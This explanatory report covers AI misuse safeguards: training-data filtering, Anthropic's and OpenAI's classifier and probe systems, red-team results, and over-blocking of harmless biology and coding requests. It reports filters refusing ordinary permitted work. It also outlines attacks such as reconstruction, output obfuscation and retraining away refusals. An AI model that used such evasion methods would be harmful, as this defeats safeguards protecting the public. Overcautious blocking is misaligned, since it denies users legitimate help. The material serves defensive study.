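The two columns come from different data and training set-ups, so comparisons between them mean little. In the Wikipedia experiment, masking lasted only as long as strict filtering, so its advantages are that it removes less neighbouring knowledge and is less affected by bad labels. In the medical experiment, suppression increased the retraining needed by a factor that rose with model size, from 3 in the smallest model to about 20 in the largest. The model lost little general knowledge but became somewhat worse at biology.

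Filtering alone did badly in the medical experiment, where about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, undid it by this measure. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens. The difference in measures probably explains part of this gap, because a model can quickly learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers, whereas answering specialised questions requires particular facts. Rathi and Radford's results fall in between. Undoing their token filter took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, but undoing their document filter took only 1.5 times as much. Filtering is generally harder to reverse than unlearning, but these studies do not support any single figure for how much harder.

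### Working it out or looking it up

A capable model might reconstruct what the developer removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, but they warn that this could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through. The experiments covered here used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they cannot rule this out. They also did not test how well a model with strong reasoning could rebuild a missing procedure from the general science it still has.

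Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data offers less protection when the model can read the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Many AI products can search the web, so this is a realistic limitation.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can usually find it without the model. This is fair for a plain fact, but a model, unlike a search engine, can also explain a difficult paper and apply it to the user's problem. They also tested circuit breaking, a technique that retrains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when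 the evaluators both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give a classifier more to detect. This helps only if the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning. Such a developer can also control which documents the model may consult, and could open a specialised library only to trusted users.

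Rathi and Radford also tested whether leaving knowledge out makes a model worse at refusing the right questions. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models that had never learned medicine also struggled to tell one branch of it from another. A developer could therefore train such a model to avoid a whole subject, but would find it hard to make the model refuse only part of it.

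### The useful science that goes too

Filters inevitably remove some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall damage on their benchmarks but acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that such tests miss. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly aggressive filter most hurt the model's performance in chemistry and biology.

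Better targeting reduces the loss of useful knowledge. Token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same reduction in medical knowledge, and the Wikipedia experiment showed a similar advantage for masking. A developer can also keep a second, complete version of the model for vetted users. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could add the missing material later without starting again. Doing this would still be expensive for an outsider.

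None of this separates useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge when the same knowledge is both. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a hazardous ability from a desirable one when the two overlap heavily. Most of the experiments removed a whole subject, such as medicine or biology, because small models show too little dangerous knowledge to measure. Removing a few hazardous techniques from virology while keeping the rest would be harder, and these results do not show how well it would work.

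### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for their biology questions but has done less to stop models from producing toxic language, which they can learn from almost any kind of text. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that filtering seems more effective against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text.

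Much of the skill required for cyberattacks is ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors and test repairs has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. Removing published attack methods would withhold some facts but leave this general ability intact. Removing the ability would take away much of what makes the model useful and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, commercially valuable.

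Researchers have tried two of the removal methods on cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues isolated a collection of cybersecurity research papers, and Jin and colleagues lowered scores on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. Both groups measured cybersecurity knowledge, by text prediction or multiple choice, but did not show that the altered model was worse at finding or exploiting a flaw in real software. For cyber misuse, leaving knowledge out can therefore only modestly supplement the other layers.

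### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can add classifiers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Anyone with a copy can run it without the classifiers, a short round of retraining can remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Leaving the knowledge out of the model is then the safeguard that takes the most work to undo. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

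Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate the danger by trying to make the model more dangerous. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model GPT-OSS, retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still performed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology, it was at most marginally more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI cited this evidence when it decided to release GPT-OSS. However, the findings apply to the models and retraining methods of that time, and a published model remains available as methods improve.

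OpenAI had also filtered the training text for GPT-OSS, whose documentation mentions removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Rathi and Radford list Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama among other models whose developers used basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers' statements they reviewed explained precisely what was removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pre-training because of competition and copyright concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer's filter resembles the ones that did well in published tests.

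Developers of specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Chan and colleagues report that when other researchers retrained Evo 2 on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, the model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that could evade immunity. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the missing ability the retraining restored.

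## How do classifier filters work?

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can leave hazardous knowledge in the model and use classifiers to check the text that goes in and out. Most classifiers are themselves language models, and each estimates how likely a text is to fall in a blocked category. Because a classifier is separate from the main model, the developer can retrain it for new threats without risking damage to the main model's other abilities. The developer can also make the classifier stricter or more lenient by changing its threshold, the score at which it blocks a text.

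Anthropic has published two generations of such a system, the first in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). That system mainly aims to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single way of prompting that works for most blocked questions in a subject area. A novice attempting a long technical process needs detailed answers at nearly every step and usually cannot recognise a wrong one, so a trick that extracts one answer is of little use. A filter can therefore leak an answer occasionally and still succeed, though this standard suits novices better than skilled people.

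### From written rules to training data

The process starts with a constitution, which for a classifier is a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, describes a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. As in refusal training, the harmless examples reduce false positives.

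Next, a language model turns the lists into example conversations. The researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse, because an ordinary assistant would refuse to write much of the material. This model writes requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

Examples produced this way tend to sound alike, so the researchers vary them by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions that come before the conversation, recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes. Each variant keeps the original label, which pushes the classifier to respond to meaning rather than wording. The researchers also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including attacks spread over long texts or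 several turns. They then add a large pool of harmless requests obtained from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. However, a classifier built this way covers only the subjects in its constitution, and only in the forms its examples take. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, found that general-purpose text filters mostly failed on requests to design toxic proteins, while a small classifier specialised in biomedical text did much better. A developer can fix such a gap fairly quickly by adding a category to the constitution in plain language and generating new examples from it.

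### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The 2025 system used an input classifier, which read the user's request, and an output classifier, which read only the model's answer. The input classifier also learned to block requests to communicate in code, since the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

Chat products display an answer as the model writes it, and few users would want to wait for a filter to check the whole text first. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the output classifier to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above the threshold, the system stops the answer.

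The training labels apply to whole answers, so the researchers had to decide how to score a partial one. They combined two rules:

*pₜ* = (1 − *ω*) σ(*zₜ*) + *ω* max[σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*zₜ*)]

*pₜ* is the estimated probability of harm after token *t*, and *zₜ* is the classifier's raw score at that token, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), converts a raw score to a probability. The weight *ω* sets the balance between the rules.

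The σ(*zₜ*) term uses the current score, so every token contributes to training, which keeps it stable. The maximum term uses the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, where one high score permanently stops the answer, but it makes training less stable because only the highest-scoring token affects the result. During training, *ω* starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters, so the classifier learns under the stable rule before it moves to the realistic one.

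The last step is setting the two classifiers' thresholds. The researchers tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, could rise by at most half a percentage point. The developer has to choose the limits before this procedure can find the best thresholds for them.

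### How the 2025 system performed

Anthropic began with a prototype that prioritised strictness above all else and refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on its Claude.ai website. To find the prototype's weaknesses, the company ran a red-teaming programme, in which people were authorised to try to defeat it, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

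About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but no participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. By Sharma and colleagues' count, the most successful participant got six answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

A filter that lets some detailed answers through can still obstruct a long project. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. It also leaves out what a determined person could do with partial answers and other sources, so it probably overstates the protection.

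One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to result from a software fault. The classifier correctly flagged the answers, but the system then displayed up to 128 more tokens. Anthropic has since treated testing the whole product, not just its classifiers, as a security requirement.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers using a random sample of the participants' prompts. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16 per cent of them, and a safety-trained model to about 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is low because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filter, so even a model without safety training did not answer the original question.

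The first version refused 44 per cent of traffic, which made it unusable, so the researchers built a second, covering chemical weapons. They based its classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. The new version cut the success rate of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

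Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them obtained answers to all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker could find that out only by trying the instructions.

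### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. Each classifier checked only half of the conversation, so an attack could get through if neither half looked dangerous on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier finds nothing to block. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it makes sense only to someone who has read the request.

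Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When Cunningham and colleagues tested it under two such attacks, its score fell to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. They were worried by the gap between the two scores because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

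Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it. It reads the request, then reads the answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes it. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise, and a request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them. The researchers did not have to train a new classifier, because their existing input classifier worked well when they also gave it the answer.

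The drawback was that filtering took about 50% more computation. The older design had used a small model to read the answers, while the exchange classifier was larger and had to read everything.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all conversations are harmless, and most are obviously so. A cascade therefore uses a classifier that needs little compute to check every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can be allowed many false positives because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

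The cost of a cascade is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of running the cheap classifier on all traffic, *c*₂ is the cost of running the expensive one on all traffic, and *f* is the fraction of traffic that the cheap classifier passes on. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. Taking *c*₂ as 1,

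*C* = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses about 43 per cent as much compute as running the more compute-intensive classifier on everything. The measured saving over the exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, mainly because the researchers had also switched to a newer, more efficient model for the compute-intensive classifier. That switch alone cut the compute needed for filtering to about a third.

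The first classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77 per cent, so any large further saving would have to come from there. Passing on 5 per cent of traffic instead of 10 would reduce the total only from 0.43 to 0.38, whereas reducing the first classifier's share to zero would bring it down to 0.10.

A cascade also gives attackers a new target, because the second classifier never checks a request that the first, which uses less compute, does not flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, that even a slightly weaker first check could give attackers a significant advantage. Cascades sometimes did better in their tests than the second classifier alone, but those tests used a fixed set of attacks, none designed to fool the first classifier. When Anthropic built its cascade, it set the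 first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its own red-teaming.

### A classifier inside the model

A probe is a classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It takes very little compute because it reuses what the main model has already computed about the meaning of a conversation, which a separate classifier would have to compute from scratch.

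The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*pₜ* = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψₜ* + *b*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *pₜ* is the estimated probability, after token *t*, that the exchange is harmful.
- *ψₜ* is the list of the main model's activations at token *t*, taken from all its layers.
- *W* is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns in training. *W*ᵀ*ψₜ* means multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the products.
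- *b* is a single learned number that shifts all the scores up or down.
- σ is the sigmoid function, as before.

A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

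Scores for individual tokens are erratic, and a single high score in an innocent answer would be enough to trigger an alarm. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over a sliding window:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋*ₘ*₊₁) / *M*

Here *zₜ* is the raw score *W*ᵀ*ψₜ* + *b*, *M* is the number of tokens in the window, which the researchers set to 16, and *z̄ₜ* is the average raw score over the window.

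If 15 tokens in a 16-token window score −2 and one scores 8, the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of about 20 per cent. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability above 99.9 per cent. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is 3 and the probability is about 95 per cent. Averaging smooths out isolated spikes but keeps sustained evidence of harm. Shorter and much longer windows worked less well in the researchers' tests. Once the probe is in use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

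Averaging over the whole conversation would create the opposite problem. If 200 tokens in a text of 10,000 score 3 and the rest score −2, the overall average is −1.9, so the harmful passage barely affects the result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long texts when trained on short ones. Training on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers changed how the probe combines its scores. One design keeps only the highest score from each of several detectors, and another takes the highest average from any window of ten tokens, so both can find a short harmful passage in a long text.

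Anthropic's probe also has to cope with answers that begin innocently. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent throughout the opening, because half of the examples that begin this way carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

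*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ* / *τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄ₛ* / *τ*)

where the sum runs over all token positions *s* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless in both conversations without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm can cut off a legitimate answer.

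On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The two separate classifiers' scores were more similar to each other than to the probe's, so the probe was better at catching what the others missed.

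In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes on those that score above a threshold, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to the Haiku classifier. The final score for these exchanges is

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

where each *z* is a raw score. Since the probe costs almost nothing, *c*₁ in the cost formula is close to zero, and *C* is about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade, and the measured saving was also about eightfold. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the new system needs about a fortieth of the computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

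Google's results support the same general design. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model. This arrangement made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

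It is less clear how well probes resist deliberate attacks. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal activations. According to the earlier study of low-compute classifiers, probes might instead be more vulnerable than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic's best evidence for its view comes from letting people attack the complete system.

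### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and paid up to $35,000 for an attack that worked on all of them. They rated a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got useful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as useful if it contained at least half as many of the key details as an answer from a model without safeguards. Language models graded the answers against a list of details for each question.

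| System | High-risk weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

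Four of the 13 attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the single exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to discover.

Red-teamers found only one weakness in 198,000 queries to the final system, which is too few to support a precise rate. The older design's rate would predict three or four, so the result could be partly luck. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. Red-teamers found eight weaknesses in about 993,000 queries to the three newer systems, while the older rate would predict about 19. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed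 the reward structure and half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

More important, a bounty programme reveals only the attacks its participants can find. None of them found an attack on the cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of programme, so it does not show that such experts would fail.

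Anthropic reports that the final system refused 0.05 per cent of a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But the company's later version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Adding the probe therefore helped most clearly by cutting the cost of filtering to an eighth of the cascade's, though it slightly increased refusals.

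### How OpenAI arranges its filter

OpenAI uses similar components in a different order. In the design it published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and kept for GPT-6 Astra in September, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the conversation goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to work through a written classification of threats. The safety reasoner decides which category, if any, an answer belongs to, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

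The main difference is that Anthropic's first check uses a probe to estimate whether an exchange is harmful, while OpenAI's uses a classifier to identify its subject. Identifying the subject is easier, and an attacker would have to hide the entire topic to get past the classifier. But the more compute-intensive model then has to process every ordinary biology question, including students' homework.

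For higher-risk uses of its larger models, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so a false alarm causes a short delay. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

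OpenAI also tries to keep its layers from making the same errors by training the model's own refusals on biological risks separately from the classifiers.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 filter on deliberately difficult examples that specialists had checked. The filter flagged 94.8 per cent of the high-risk examples in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not give matching false-positive rates, and Anthropic counts successful attacks instead of missed examples, so these results do not show which company's filter is stronger.

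The cybersecurity figures do suggest that checking both sides of a conversation helps less than one might expect. The filter caught 74.9 per cent of cases from the prompt and 79.8 per cent from the answer. If the two checks failed independently, and if the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, they would together miss only about 5 per cent:

(1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.05

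The filter actually missed 19.4 per cent. On those assumptions, a request that gets past the check on the prompt is unusually likely to produce an answer that gets past the check on the output.

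## Who is blocked by mistake, and how is the line drawn?

A developer's choice of threshold determines how many harmless requests a classifier blocks. Anthropic explained its choice for biology with a diagram that sorts requests into four bands, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The filter should allow the clearly harmless requests. The next band is the safety margin, which contains requests that are very probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks anyway to miss fewer dangerous ones. The last two bands are dual-use work, such as professional virology, and clearly harmful requests. Anthropic blocks both on purpose.

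The margin exists because a disguised dangerous request may score no higher than a student's question about the same virus, in which case any threshold that blocks the request also blocks the question.

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the classifier's blocking threshold, which takes effect at once but lets more dangerous requests through. It can also train the classifier to better distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, which takes weeks but need not weaken the filter. Moving a subject from the blocked list to the allowed list, by contrast, changes what the filter is meant to stop.

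The lists also determine what counts as a mistake. Anthropic uses "false positive" for a block on content that the classifier was not meant to catch. By this definition, a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question has worked as intended, even though the researcher is harmless. The resulting false-positive rate leaves out much of the disruption to professionals' work.

### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

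Suppose that a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its filter catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest, which comes to about 5,000 harmless exchanges. The share of blocks that are correct is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9 per cent

The filter correctly classifies 95 per cent of dangerous exchanges and 99.95 per cent of harmless ones, but more than 98 per cent of its blocks are mistakes because only one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous (the base rate). A single block is therefore very weak evidence against a user, and a developer who closed accounts after one block would nearly always punish an innocent person.

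The next table shows what might happen if the developer widened the margin.

| Invented setting | Dangerous exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow margin | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Wider margin | 98 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Nearly the whole subject blocked | 99 | 500,000 | 0.02% |

The first widening stops three more dangerous exchanges and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 15,000 for each extra dangerous one stopped. The second stops one more dangerous exchange and blocks another 450,000 harmless ones. Returns usually diminish because the filter catches the easily recognised requests first.

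Whether a wider margin is worth its price depends on how bad the two mistakes are. If *p* is the probability that an exchange is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from letting a dangerous one through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking does less harm than allowing when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If a miss is 15,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the developer should block any exchange with more than about a 0.007 per cent chance of being dangerous. Blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless can therefore be reasonable if *H* is that large. *H* would be much smaller if most people who received a dangerous answer could not act on it, or could have found it elsewhere.

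An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. In the first row of the table, the filter wrongly blocks one exchange in 2,000. But if only 100,000 of the 10 million exchanges concern biology, and all the wrong blocks fall among them, the filter wrongly blocks one in 20 exchanges about biology and none about anything else.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic chose a very wide margin when it released Claude Fable 5 to general users on 9 June 2026. It set up the system to pass blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, and most requests about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 this way. Anthropic also gave a small group of vetted organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

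Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

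The filter also had to cover school biology because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate the dangerous parts of biology from the rest. It later estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

Users soon found that the filter also blocked harmless questions. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) describes a user who asked about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Instead of an answer, the user got a notice that the safeguards "may flag safe, normal content as well" and a referral to Opus 4.8. Business Insider got the same kind of response to questions about cancer. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the over-blocking became a running joke,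 and some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task.

Anthropic, however, said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, a figure that also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Both accounts can be true because most people never asked Fable 5 about biology, while those who did could expect the filter to stop them most of the time.

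### Redrawing the line

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

In August, Anthropic announced that the new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and it could give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests on those blocked subjects went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as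 the fallback for biology.

The size of the reduction suggests that most of the blocks at launch happened because the classifier was crude, and that school biology and weapons research are easier to tell apart than the June filter made them seem. However, the 85 per cent figure measures the drop in fallbacks and doesn't show whether dangerous requests now get through more often. The remaining 15 per cent includes both mistakes, which further training may correct, and dual-use requests that Anthropic means to block.

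Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August reduction rather than a further one.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic began letting all users of Fable search source code for vulnerabilities, but because the model was more capable, the company chose a wider safety margin around the tasks it still blocked. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 at launch, but more than those of Opus 5.

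The wider margin measurably affected ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a difference between their scores reflects the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because of its cyber safeguards, on tasks that paddo says had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

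Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's early tests found about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If these two subjects accounted for all the blocks, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1, since

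0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55

The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be well above or below this estimate. Still, the estimate suggests that by the autumn the filter was interrupting programmers more often than people asking about biology.

If the reductions of 85 and 40 per cent applied to the same traffic, biology blocks would now be at about 9 per cent of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.60). This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two changes on different models and at different times. The reductions have mainly helped students, patients and clinicians. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

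### Testing both kinds of mistake

A developer can make a filter look safe by testing it only on dangerous questions, or look helpful by testing it only on harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested both. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions in this benchmark, and a question went in only after three rounds of review and general agreement. The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, divided the questions into three tiers:

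- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 questions) covers a very small body of knowledge with the highest potential for misuse, such as how to acquire dangerous pathogens. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove it from training data and that models refuse it to everyone except specially vetted safety testers.
- **Biomedical DURC** (149 questions) covers "dual-use research of concern", which includes general methods for engineering viruses. Verified scientists with institutional oversight should have access to it, and general users should not.
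- **Related Biology** (144 questions) covers material that models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary, and consist of harmless or widely known information about sensitive subjects.

Between April and July 2026, the researchers asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. Three other AI models graded the responses by majority vote. A response that gave the requested information counted as an answer, even if it included warnings. A response that gave only general information counted as a refusal, so a model could pass the test on a dangerous question by giving a safe completion.

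Refusal rates on the first two tiers combined ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. The table gives the results for some of the models. On 2 July, the researchers retested four of them with the same questions and grading.

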